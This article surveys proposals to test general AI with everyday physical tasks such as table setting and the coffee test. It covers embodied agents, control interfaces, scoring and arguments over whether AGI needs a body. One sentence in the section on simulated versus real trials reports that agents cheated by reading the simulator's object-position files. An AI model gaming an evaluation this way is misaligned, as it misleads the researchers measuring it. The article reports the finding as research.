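# Everyday physical tasks as a test of general intelligence in AI models

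## What a composite task is and how a language model is given a body

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the breadth of human ability. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of work, such as playing chess or reading X-rays, and may well do it better than any human. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines that could do almost any work that had until then needed "a human intelligence". Taken literally, that includes physical work such as cooking. Researchers still disagree about whether AGI should include physical ability, and some definitions count only mental abilities.

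One proposed test of generality uses everyday physical tasks. Setting a table for three people in an unfamiliar home requires several abilities at once but no special education. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call such a job a composite task, and they regard the ability to do such jobs as a key difference between AGI and earlier AI. An atomic action, by contrast, can hardly be broken down any further. In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) give pressing a button as an example.

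Most candidates for the test are multimodal models, which are large language models that take in images or video as well as text. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, is a multimodal model built for broad use rather than for robots in particular. It has no body of its own, so researchers give it a real or simulated one by feeding it camera images and turning its answers into movement. A model that perceives and acts through a body is called an embodied agent.

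### Setting a table for three

Zhang and colleagues, who tested seventeen models in a simulated home, give a worked example. They tell the model in words that it has three minutes to get the dining table ready for three people. The model also receives a list of permitted actions and a first observation, which consists of a strip of three camera views (left, ahead and right) and a text file listing the name, colour, position and type of each object in the scene.

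The model answers with a line or two of reasoning and a command. In the example, it first commands the body to walk to the table. The simulator moves the virtual body, takes new pictures and sends them back with a note on what the hands are holding. Three teacups stand in disorder on the table, so the model next commands the body to pick one up. This cycle repeats until the model issues a command that ends the task or the time runs out.

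Designers differ on how many actions the model may choose before it receives a new observation. The instructions for a home robot in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) require the model to take exactly one action, wait, and then plan again. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets the model plan several actions ahead and make a new plan when one fails, which requires fewer calls to the model.

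Each of the abilities has its own place in the job:

- **Language.** "For three people" fixes the number of places, although the sentence mentions no cup or plate.
- **Perception.** The agent has to find the cups, including one half hidden by a teapot, and tell clean from dirty.
- **Spatial reasoning.** Three seats have to share the edge of the table, with each cup within reach of the person who will use it.
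- **Movement.** The hand must close on the cup, carry it past the teapot and let go at the right moment.
- **Social knowledge.** People expect certain things at a meal, and a small child's place should not get a sharp knife.

Zhang and colleagues classify table setting as social activity rather than spatial intelligence, and their example suggests why. In it, the agent declares the job finished once the teacups are neatly arranged. No camera image can show whether that makes the table ready for three people, because the answer depends on the people.

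### The loop in symbols

Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made with incomplete information. The version below follows Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialWorld*, a collection of 760 simulated tasks. At step *t*:

- *sₜ* is the hidden state: everything that is true of the home at that moment, including the forks in the closed drawer.
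- *oₜ* is the observation: what the camera shows.
- *aₜ* is the action, for example "open the drawer".
- *g* is the goal in words.
- *hₜ* = (*o₁*, *a₁*, …, *oₜ*) is the history of everything observed and done so far.

Three relations then describe the whole process:

*aₜ* ~ π(*aₜ* | *hₜ*, *g*)

*sₜ₊₁* ~ T(*sₜ₊₁* | *sₜ*, *aₜ*)

*oₜ₊₁* ~ Ω(*oₜ₊₁* | *sₜ₊₁*)

In the first line, π is the policy, the rule that turns a history and a goal into an action. Here the policy is the multimodal model. The second line describes how the physical world responds. T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. The sign ~ means "drawn from", since the same command may work once and fail the next time if the cup slips. In the third line, Ω stands for the camera, which turns the new state into a new picture.

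"Partially observable" means that the model receives *o* and never *s*. The forks are in *s* from the beginning but enter *o* only after somebody opens the drawer, so the agent has to look for them. The agent also needs its history, because the drawer is out of view once it turns back to the table. Without *hₜ*, the agent would have to search the kitchen again for every fork.

Tests also differ in what they put into *o*. Gao and colleagues give the model only a single first-person image. Zhang and colleagues give it a list of the objects in their simulated home, with names and positions copied directly from the hidden state, so the model doesn't have to do much of the perception itself.

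### What the model has to do itself

The experimenters also choose what counts as an action. A control interface is the set of commands a model uses to move a body, and it largely determines which abilities the test requires. The table uses a single cup as the example for every interface, ordered from the most detailed commands to the least detailed.

| Control interface | What the model puts out | What comes from elsewhere | What the model must supply |
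|---|---|---|---|
| Motor forces | A force for each joint, many times a second | Almost nothing | Everything, including balance, grip and timing |
| Hand positions | A point in space, an angle, and "close gripper" | The joint movements that bring the hand there | Perception, spatial reasoning, the course of each movement |
| Written code | A short program that finds, grasps and places the cup | Routines for detecting objects and planning motion | The plan, much of the geometry, provision for errors |
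| Skill library | "Pick up the cup" | The whole movement | Understanding the request, choosing and ordering the steps, social knowledge |
| Trained robot model (VLA) | "Put the cup beside the left plate", passed on to the VLA | Recognising the cup and moving it | Breaking the goal into short instructions, or nothing if the VLA works alone |

General-purpose models are too slow for the lowest level of robot control. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes an attempt to have the model directly control a four-legged robot's walking at fifty commands a second. The attempt lasted five seconds because the model could not produce commands fast enough. With robot arms, Astra specifies positions for the hand, and conventional software calculates how the joints should move.

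A hand position usually takes seven numbers. Yang and colleagues use three for the shift in space, three for the rotation and one for whether the gripper is open or closed. The interface in *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model check these visually instead of guessing them. It draws a virtual gripper over the camera picture, and the model moves it, checks the new picture and corrects it as often as necessary before the real arm follows. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Astra, which came out in September 2026, is good at giving the precise positions itself, whereas earlier general models gave high-level instructions to another system.

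With written code, the model writes a program that controls the robot. How much the model must work out itself depends on how many ready-made commands the designers provide. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied these commands across twelve models. Success rose as they added high-level commands and fell as they removed them, but they warn that such commands can hide failures in low-level reasoning.

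A skill library goes further and offers the model whole actions by name, though Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) count at least five senses of "skill" in robotics in *Weights or Skills?*. Williams reports that in an early case, Google's SayCan of 2022, a language model split the cleaning of a spill into steps such as obtaining a rag, and other software carried them out. The household robot in *Pixel* (2026) divides the work similarly. A Gemini model turns the user's request into a sequence of skills from a fixed list, and a separate trained policy moves the robot. The model rejects the whole request if any part of it is not on the list. It also compares camera images with a written standard for each skill. For tidying the couch, both pillows must be upright and fully visible. Some libraries let the model decide a little more. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), the model picks a skill and a number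 that adjusts it, and a motion generator produces the body's movement.

Zhang and colleagues' home study is also near this end of the ladder. Its model commands a body to move to a named cup and pick it up, so poor finger control cannot explain a low score.

The last row of the table, the vision-language-action model (VLA), works differently from the others. It has learned from robot data to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) explains the first one, Google's RT-2 of 2023. Given an instruction and a picture, RT-2 returned a short string of numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took another picture, and the cycle repeated, dozens of times for a single task. The training data included more than 130,000 demonstrations, which people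 recorded over seventeen months by steering thirteen robots by remote control. A VLA can run the whole loop alone, or it can carry out instructions one at a time from a general-purpose model. In the second case, credit for completing a task has to be divided between the two models.

### Scores and comparisons

The strictest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the whole task. Gao and colleagues compute it by inspecting the final state of each attempt:

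success rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *V*(*s*_final)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and the checker *V* returns 1 if the final state meets the goal and 0 if it does not. The order of the steps does not matter. This suits table setting, where many arrangements are acceptable. Peng and colleagues also allow for this by defining a task as a set of possible starting states paired with a set of acceptable final states. Since a success rate does not measure wasted effort, Gao and colleagues also report step efficiency. If a person needs twenty steps for a task and the model succeeds in forty, the model scores 0.5.

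Partial credit gives points for completing part of a task, so an agent can score high without ever finishing one. Suppose a table needs three plates, three cups, three forks and three knives, and in each of ten attempts the agent puts eleven of the twelve items in the right place. Its average partial credit is 92 out of 100, but its success rate is zero. Zhang and colleagues give partial credit in several forms. For tidying a room, they count the share of items put away correctly. For table setting, human experts or an automatic system rate how sensible and neat the result is, so a score of 30 would be a rating of quality rather than a 30% success rate.

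*RoboICL* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on three tasks with a real robot. It reports mean progress of 14.45 with no demonstration, 63.33 with one and 78.89 with three. These progress scores don't show how often the robot finished a task.

A human baseline is the result that people achieve on the same task. Burnell and colleagues want people to be tested under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions, response format and tools. They also want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Robot tests seldom meet this standard. Zhang and colleagues did not measure human performance, but assumed that people could do the tasks reliably because young children do similar things. In the study by Fu and colleagues, seven of the paper's authors, each with at least two years' experience of programming robots, wrote programs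 with the same commands that the models had and reached 88.5 per cent. However, they could test and debug their programs first, while the models had a single try. Their result is a fair measure of what the commands allow, but weak evidence of how ordinary people would do. Timing a family laying a real table by hand would not provide a suitable baseline either, because a person who had to work through three still pictures and a menu of commands might do much worse.

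Finally, a trial may be simulated or real. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, and nothing breaks, but it can make the task too easy. A simulator can pause while the model works out its next command. In a real kitchen, Astra pauses for seconds at a time, according to Williams, which is long enough for someone to move the cup. The simulator's files also contain the exact position of every object. Hu and colleagues found that agents may cheat by reading those files, and had to block access to them. In their real trials, depth measurements were so sparse and noisy that the agent had to work from flat images.

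### Necessary and sufficient

Failing these tests shows that a model is not AGI only if passing is necessary for general intelligence, meaning that a system that cannot do everyday physical tasks is not general, whatever else it can do. Concluding that a model is AGI because it passed requires a different claim, that passing is sufficient. The two claims are easy to confuse, but either may be true without the other.

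Peng and colleagues come close to the first claim, arguing that the evaluation of AGI should be rooted in embodied physical and social interaction, and that only systems that pass such tests can be expected to fit into human daily life. The last point is weaker than it seems, since a generally intelligent system might still be useless in a kitchen. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject the requirement outright. They define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they consider these part of the machine's equipment, not its mind. Burnell and colleagues take a position in between, listing motor movements alongside speech and text as one kind of output.

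OpenAI's long-standing definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", does not mention a body. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that the company presented Astra in September 2026 as the likely onset of AGI. Someone who thinks AGI requires physical competence could accept every result OpenAI published that day and still reject that claim.

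The second claim has a more practical problem. *HuGe* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, reports that robot arms controlled by specially trained models already complete long tasks such as table setting and coffee preparation. A robot that can set tables and do nothing else is narrow AI. Adding chores to the list does not obviously help, since, as Peng and colleagues themselves point out, if *N* tasks are not enough for generality, then neither are *N* + 1. Their answer is that the supply of tasks must be unlimited and not fixed beforehand. No tester can run an unlimited number of trials, but a tester can choose rooms, objects and requests that the system has not met in training or practice. Researchers call success under those conditions transfer, and a claim of sufficiency would have to rest on it far more than on success at any single task.

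## The case for testing general intelligence with everyday physical tasks

The idea of judging a machine's intelligence by what it can do in the physical world is older than language models. It began as a complaint about the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that test a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) reports that critics objected that the test focused too much on language and had no grounding in the physical world.

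### The Total Turing Test and the employment test

Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, proposed a harder version of the Turing Test called the Total Turing Test. To pass, a robot must do everything that real people can do, among real objects and other people, and nobody must be able to tell its performance from a person's. Harnad does not require genius, since almost everyone would fail if the test required the work of Einstein.

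Harnad's main reason is based on how science narrows down theories. One could invent endless laws of motion that hold for only some movements of some objects, and most of them could never be extended into the true laws. He thinks partial imitations of the mind have the same weakness. Many different designs can play chess or answer questions about a simplified world, but each further ability that a test requires rules some of them out. He also doubts that chess-playing is a part of the mind independent of seeing, moving and reasoning.

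Harnad also argues that the ability to talk about objects probably rests on the ability to deal with them, because some words have to get their meaning from contact with things. A person who tried to learn a language from a dictionary alone would only be led from one unknown word to another. In 1991 he found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects "till doomsday" on nothing but "hearsay". Language models trained mostly on text now come close to doing that, so this argument looks weaker now, but the comparison with laws of motion does not depend on it.

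Harnad also argues that the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment against the Turing test, does not apply to a robot. Searle imagines following written rules for exchanging Chinese symbols well enough to pass for a Chinese pen-pal, without understanding a word. Harnad accepts this argument for typed conversation, but not for a machine that must see. If Searle receives only the output of the machine's light sensors, he is not doing everything the machine does, so his failure to see does not show that the machine fails to see. If he looks at the objects himself, he sees them. This argument is about having a mind, which Harnad treats as the same question as being intelligent, and he concedes that no test of behaviour can guarantee a mind. The argument is not needed by someone who cares only about what a machine can do.

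In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with a more practical "employment test." It requires AI programs to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, reprints his sample of 22 jobs from an American employment listing. At least eight are manual, including dishwasher, roofer's helper and small engine repairer, while others, such as paralegal and proofreader, are desk work. Nilsson expected colleagues to find the test far too difficult, but he argued that doing such jobs is what human-level AI means.

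*What is AGI?*, published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, explains that he later refined the test so that machines need only be able to automate the jobs. Whether anyone actually automates a job depends on other things, and some jobs, such as making buggy whips, disappear. MIRI suggests giving machines a vocational exam for every job on a fixed list, but admits that this would be somewhat unfair because probably no single human could pass them all.

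The fraction of jobs machines can do has another weakness as a measure of generality, because a thousand specialised machines could do a thousand jobs between them. Nilsson had seen this, and he argued for building a single system that people could teach to do any of those jobs.

### A cup of coffee in a strange house

The best-known everyday test, making a cup of coffee, started as a prediction that machines would fail. In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's blog post *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes his reasons. He said a person needs ten or twenty years of life to learn all the steps, which include walking through a house, opening doors, taking a wrong turn and going back, and recognising what might be a coffee machine. He thought a robot would have to learn them too, because nobody could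 program them. The post argues that Wozniak confused learning with problem-solving, since a visitor finds a friend's kitchen in seconds. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak also set the task as a challenge on another occasion, saying it should be the goal of some 15-year-old inventor.

J. Storrs Hall, a researcher in AI and nanotechnology, turned the remark into a protocol for a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* contains his version:

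1. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or flat and has to ring or knock.
2. It explains itself to the householder and enters once she invites it in. She has agreed to the test, but she has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of robots.
3. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee to her taste and serves it in another room.

The robot may ask questions at any point, and will sometimes have to, but nobody may help it physically.

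Robots of the time fell short in vision, speech and handling objects, but Hall thought the major advance would be to coordinate all of these skills in pursuit of one goal. Engineers usually give a narrow system a problem that they have already defined. In the strange house, Hall wrote, "the robot has to find the problems as well as to solve them". For example, it has to notice for itself that the filter papers have run out.

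He also explained why cheating would be uneconomical. A team could store a description of every coffee machine ever manufactured, but it could not afford to program the hand movements for every machine, worktop and coffee tin. Even if it could, it would be "much cheaper simply to build a coffeemaker into the robot". The only economical way to pass would therefore be to build a robot that learns, and such a robot could learn other chores as well. This argument depends on costs, which change, and it leaves open whether a specialised robot could pass.

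People claimed more for the test as they repeated it. Hall called it a *pons asinorum*, the old name for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past, though getting past it did not prove that a student was a mathematician. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which came out of the workshop and which Hall co-wrote, made the much bigger claim that the test could "stand as a Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI". Hall had also written that he "would guess" that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in different homes could make coffee in the vast majority of houses. The article repeats the estimate without the word "guess", and neither version gives any data. MIRI quotes a shorter version of the test, in which a robot enters an average American house and works out how to make coffee. This version leaves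 out the householder, which removes most of the social part of the test.

### The wider roadmap and Brooks's two jobs

Adams and colleagues included making coffee as one of several scenarios. They wanted research groups with very different methods to be able to compare their progress, so they chose tasks with different physical demands.

| Scenario | What the system has to do | Body |
|---|---|---|
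| Video games | Learn a wide range of games, including some its developers did not know, from picture, sound and score | A game controller |
| Preschool | Build with blocks, talk, throw balls and act out roles | A robot or a virtual figure |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum and pass the children's assessments | None |
| Stories and scenes | Retell a film in words, or a story as a film | None |
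| High school | Make academic progress in a real class and get on with the other students | A figure on a screen, while other equipment or hidden staff do the seeing and hearing |
| Coffee | Hall's protocol | A robot |

They mention the view that AGI can arise only in a body like ours but do not adopt it. They argue that until engineers can build such a body, some projects should replace vision and fine movement with a stand-in and work on the rest.

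The article also warns that developers could handle a long list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each and adding a simple switch that picks the right one. To prevent this, Adams and colleagues propose setting a few dozen closely related tasks, each fairly broad, in a place that the developers do not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. They sort human competence into fourteen areas, from memory and planning to emotion, and suggest that a system that did well in 90 per cent of them, across several scenarios, could fairly claim to be almost at AGI. This threshold fits poorly with the emphasis on coordination, because actuation, which covers physical skills, tool use and navigation, is only one of the fourteen areas. A system that failed only in actuation would still score 93 per cent.

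The roboticist Rodney Brooks preferred whole jobs to lists of tasks as tests. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, he describes a robot that looks after an ageing man at home for ten or twenty years. It must recognise people from limited evidence, such as someone in similar clothes having left the next room a minute ago. It must know that a used tissue on the floor needs different treatment from a sock. When the man starts forgetting nouns, it must work out what "the red thing over there" means. Later it must lift his frail body out of bed while the two of them negotiate each movement. One morning his pyjamas are wet and he asks the robot not to tell his children. Brooks expects a robot with human-level intelligence to weigh such a request and be able to explain its decision.

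Brooks's other example is a planner with no body, which designs a hospital's dialysis ward and converses with its clients by speech and documents. Brooks stipulates that nobody has designed such a ward before, so the planner has no earlier examples to learn from. It has to think of corridor widths, the boredom of relatives in the waiting room, and what happens to patients on a day when the roads are blocked, without being told that any of these matter. Brooks therefore only partly supports a physical test. He asks for competence in situations that nobody has prepared, and he accepts that one of his two candidates could show it without a body.

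### The Tong Test

Peng and colleagues make the case most systematically. Their test is named after the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general". It would run mainly in a virtual world where the AI interacts with objects and with people who join through virtual-reality equipment. The article proposes the test but contains no scores, although members of the group later tested seventeen models in a simulated home.

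Peng and colleagues require five things of an AGI. It must be able to do an unlimited number of tasks that nobody has defined beforehand, and it must set its own tasks without waiting for instructions. It needs values in line with those of human society to determine which tasks are worth setting. It must also understand cause and effect, and it must have a body, which can be virtual.

They connect most of these in what they call a value-causality-behaviour chain. A monkey's hunger gives it the goal of getting bananas. Because of gravity, it cannot jump two metres to reach them, so it climbs the tree. Cleaning a messy table has the same structure. Somebody's wish for tidiness creates the task, physical laws determine how things can be stacked stably, and the two together lead to a series of actions.

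Household examples illustrate the argument for a physical and social setting. A baby sits crying on the floor. A hundred-dollar bill lies next to spilled coffee, and a robot that is clearing up might throw it away. A small child asks for sharp scissors. A language model could answer written questions about all of these correctly, but a written question already identifies what matters, whereas an agent in the room has to notice it. In their test of values, Peng and colleagues therefore leave a cup at the very edge of a table, give no instruction, and see whether the agent moves it to safety.

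#### Levels taken from child development

Scores cover six dimensions, five of them abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning) and the sixth values. Each dimension has five levels. The value levels rise from survival needs through emotional and social values to the good of the group. A task receives a level in every dimension it draws on, so cleaning a table might need vision at level 2, motor skill at level 3, reasoning at level 3 and values at level 2. An agent's level in each dimension is the level of the hardest task it can complete in that dimension. Its score is a list of six numbers, such as (3, 4, 3, 1, 2, 2), rather than a single pass or fail.

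The ability levels come partly from infant development scales, and also from expert judgement and a review of how AI has developed. Psychologists have long had to test subjects who cannot take a written exam. Their scales already list which abilities appear at which stage, and their tasks test seeing, moving and understanding together. In the mirror test, for example, an experimenter secretly puts a dot on a child's forehead. If the child sees her reflection and touches the dot on her own forehead, she shows that she recognises herself.

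A scale based on child development works only if machines gain abilities in roughly the same order as children, and they often do not. GPT-4 passed a bar exam at a time when no general-purpose model could have cleared a table. Similarly, an agent might complete a level 5 task but fail one at level 2, and reporting only the highest level reached would hide that failure. Adams and colleagues also drew on developmental psychology, but they chose not to put their competences in order because systems built with different approaches to AI acquire them in different sequences.

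#### An unlimited supply of tasks

Peng and colleagues consider no finite list of tasks sufficient, so their software generates new ones. It describes a scene as a graph of objects and relations, together with all the properties that can change over time, such as how full a cup is. A task is a change from one state of the scene to another, such as filling an empty cup. The software picks a pair of states and builds the matching 3D scene. It makes new scenes for every test so that developers cannot train on them in advance.

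The supply of everyday physical tasks is unlimited because positions vary continuously. Even moving a cup by a centimetre creates a new scene. An agent that had mastered only one kitchen could therefore do infinitely many tasks, so a test's value depends heavily on how much the sampled tasks differ. Peng and colleagues suggest that testers choose tasks that represent many combinations of abilities and values.

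Good values are the most contestable of the Tong Test's five requirements. An intelligent but indifferent agent might see the cup at the table's edge, predict the fall and do nothing. It would fail despite understanding the situation perfectly. Requiring good values may be sensible before letting a machine into a home, but it makes the Tong Test partly a test of character, and a low value score alone is weak evidence of how intelligent the agent is.

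### The shared argument, step by step

These proposals rest on much the same reasoning, which none of them sets out in full. It can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence is breadth plus coordination: a general system has many abilities and can bring the right ones together for a goal.
2. Developers can train a system for fixed tests of single skills one at a time, so passing such tests does not show that it is general.
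3. Developers cannot prepare a system in this way for open-ended combinations of skills, such as chores in homes they have never seen.
4. Young children manage such combinations without special training, so the tasks need no more than ordinary human intelligence.
5. Therefore success across a wide and unforeseen range of everyday physical tasks is strong evidence of general intelligence, and a system that fails where children succeed still lacks part of it.

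The first premise is a definition, so experiments cannot refute it, though people can reject it in favour of another definition. The other three premises are empirical, and some are better supported than others.

Chess programs show that a machine can excel at one skill without having general intelligence. As MIRI recalls, leading researchers wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess programs later beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that exams written for people can also mislead when given to an AI, because their designers meant them to distinguish one person from another. A law exam, for example, doesn't test whether candidates can find the exam room, because examiners can assume that people have this ability.

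The claim that nobody can prepare for open-ended combinations is much less certain. MIRI's author writes that in the 1960s he might have taken a car like Google's driverless one as a sign of AGI, since it has to act quickly in a complex, uncertain world. But Google built it using what he calls "cheats", such as precise, premade maps of almost every road. Homes are harder to map than roads because they are private and people keep moving things, but the example still shows that a task can look open-ended until someone finds a shortcut. Hall's argument about costs implies only that a shortcut is unlikely.

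The proposals agree that children can cope with ordinary life but disagree widely about the age. Wozniak spoke of ten or twenty years of learning and Hall of a ten-year-old with a week's practice, while Charcoal Design suggested that most three-year-olds could boil a kettle if they were tall enough. None of them tested children. It is safe to assume that children can do simple jobs like fetching and tidying, but each harder job needs evidence.

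The argument also has a gap, because its definition of generality does not mention a body, and Brooks's dialysis planner faces an open-ended combination of problems without one. The premises directly support only a test full of surprises, physical or not. Physical tests do have two advantages. Everyday chores need no schooling, so nobody can blame a failure on missing textbook knowledge, and a real room contains complications that exam writers would not have thought to include.

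### Becoming intelligent, being intelligent and showing it

"AGI needs a body" can mean that a system needs one to become intelligent, to be intelligent, or to show convincingly that it is. People often confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

The claim that a system needs a body to become intelligent is about how it learns. Harnad leans towards this claim when he suggests that words must get their meaning from contact with things. Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue outright in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that AGI cannot emerge without embodiment. A household test measures what a system can do but doesn't show how it learned. Still, if a model that had learned from text alone managed an unfamiliar kitchen well on its first attempt, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

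Tan and Jaiswal point out that a planner cannot find a feasible route without knowing what makes a route feasible, including the headroom and the load the floor will bear. They anticipate the objection that this is robotics and not AGI, which is where definitions of AGI that exclude the body draw the line. They reply that the same reasoning could exclude vision and language too, until only abstract learning, planning and reasoning remained, and that early AI research showed how much such abstractions leave out. Their reply shows that any such line is hard to justify, but it does not establish that a system needs a body to be intelligent, since Brooks's planner also has to know how wide a corridor should be without ever walking down one.

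Tan and Jaiswal's central prediction is that most discerning researchers will not accept that an AI has artificial general intelligence (AGI) until it has successfully controlled a robot in "live, uncontrolled interactions for an extended period of time". They observe that no agreed test for AGI exists, so recognition will depend on a consensus among leading researchers. Superhuman play at chess and Go did not produce that consensus, and neither did language models' high marks in law and mathematics. Good results on written tests of common sense would persuade some people. Controlling a robot is a different kind of test because real-world situations do not repeat exactly, events continue while the AI decides what to do, and nobody can restart the world after a mistake.

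A swimmer keeps her ability to swim on dry land, but she can prove it only in water. Similarly, a body might be necessary to demonstrate intelligence even if it isn't necessary for intelligence itself. Harnad holds nearly the reverse: he thinks typed conversation alone might be enough to convince us, as a pen-pal's letters are, but that producing it may still require the ability to deal with objects.

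Tan and Jaiswal's claim is partly a forecast about opinion, which has since shifted. In 2023 they could write that few people thought AGI had arrived, but by September 2026 OpenAI was presenting a new model as the likely beginning of AGI. They also argue by elimination that real-world performance must be the truer sign, because games, exams and written tests of common sense have failed to convince people. That does not follow, because sceptics might find a reason to reject the robot too. The essay is more persuasive as an account of why the other tests disappointed people. It also leaves open how much a simulation can prove, because its definition of embodiment includes virtual environments but the demonstration it asks for has to take place in the real world.

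### Scoring a vague task

One objection is that everyday tasks are too vague to measure anything. Unlike chess, "get the table ready" has no rules or winner, and two families may disagree about whether a table is ready. Supporters admit much of this. Adams and colleagues write that their challenge is "not nearly as well specified as a chess contest". Brooks offers no simple metric for his two jobs and compares them to a doctorate, which nobody can earn by taking a multiple-choice test.

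Testers can partly answer this objection by writing detailed protocols. Hall's instructions already specify where the robot starts, who the householder may be and what help is allowed. Mantic's *In what year will a robot be created*, a forecasting question about the coffee test, is more detailed because forecasters need to know when an answer counts as correct. It requires the robot to identify the coffee and the water, operate the appliances, take the steps in a logical order and adjust to whatever equipment it finds, all within twenty minutes, roughly the time an average person would need.

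The other part is to check only the final state. Peng and colleagues write the set of acceptable final states as:

φ = {*s* | *fᵢ*(*s*) = *tᵢ*, *i* = 1, 2, …, *k*}

Here *s* is a state of the home, each *fᵢ* is a feature that testers can measure, *tᵢ* is the value it should have, and *k* is the number of features. Suppose the householder wants black coffee with one sugar in the living room. Four features are enough: the drink is coffee, the amount of milk is zero, the number of sugars is one, and the cup is in the living room. Every state with those values passes, regardless of which cup the robot chose or how often it opened the wrong cupboard. The request can be vague as long as the testers settle the features before the trial.

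Testers who check only the final state can miss bad conduct along the way. A robot could make perfect coffee after entering a home uninvited and stepping on a cat. Several of Adams and colleagues' example tasks concern the robot's conduct during the job. It must not collide with people, walls, furniture or pets, and it must respond properly if it has knocked on the wrong door. Testers therefore need a list of violations as well as a target.

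The more exactly testers describe a task, the more easily developers can train for it. For this reason, Adams and colleagues prefer fairly broad families of tasks to highly specific ones. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the scoring rules but keeping the home, the equipment and the householder's request secret until the day of the test.

A tester can judge coffee making and most of table setting by inspecting the final state. This works less well for the cup at the table's edge, because the tester gives no goal and has to decide afterwards what the agent's behaviour reveals about its values. Brooks's care robot has no final state to inspect, and Brooks accepts that people would have to keep challenging and evaluating it for many years.

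## The case for testing general intelligence without a body

Researchers who reject household tasks as a test of AGI do so on two different grounds. Some regard general intelligence as purely cognitive, so a machine that knows, reasons and learns as well as a person has all of it, even if it cannot lift a cup. François Chollet, while an AI researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because enough practice can produce skill without intelligence. His objection applies equally to law exams and chess.

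### Levels of AGI

"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, compares nine earlier definitions of AGI and sets out six principles for a good one. The third is that a definition should cover cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks, which the paper treats as essential, include learning a new skill and knowing when to ask someone for help. According to the paper, physical ability makes a system more general but is not a precondition of AGI.

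The levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. A Competent AGI matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an Expert AGI the 90th percentile and an Exceptional AGI the 99th. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and similar models as Emerging, the level below Competent, which means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A household robot could move up these levels only by also learning a wide range of cognitive tasks.

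The paper gives two reasons for leaving out physical tasks: most existing definitions of general intelligence concern non-physical tasks, and robots lag behind other AI. The first describes how people use the term, and the second explains why a physical requirement would be inconvenient, but neither shows that general intelligence doesn't include physical skill.

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky still expected machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, suggests that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world in large part for convenience, once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a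 person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

The third principle matters a great deal because, under Morris and colleagues' approach, testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. If physical tasks counted, a system that could never lay a table would fail at once. Showing that a system is an AGI would take much longer, because testers would have to keep adding new tasks. The system would have to pass a very high percentage of them, though probably not all, since individual people also have uneven abilities and are still generally intelligent.

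### Ten components of a mind

Hendrycks and colleagues regard hands and touch sensors as equipment, and they turn the cognitive view into a score. The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten components from the theory, each worth up to 10 per cent, and count a system that scores 100 per cent as an AGI. They describe tasks and give examples rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, and anyone may check by hand whether a system can do the tasks.

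| Component | One of the example tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know whether a sandwich takes longer to make than bread | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out the odds of a six among several dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around a friend's dates | 0% | 7% |
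| Working memory | Facing the kitchen window, say whether the fridge is left or right | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
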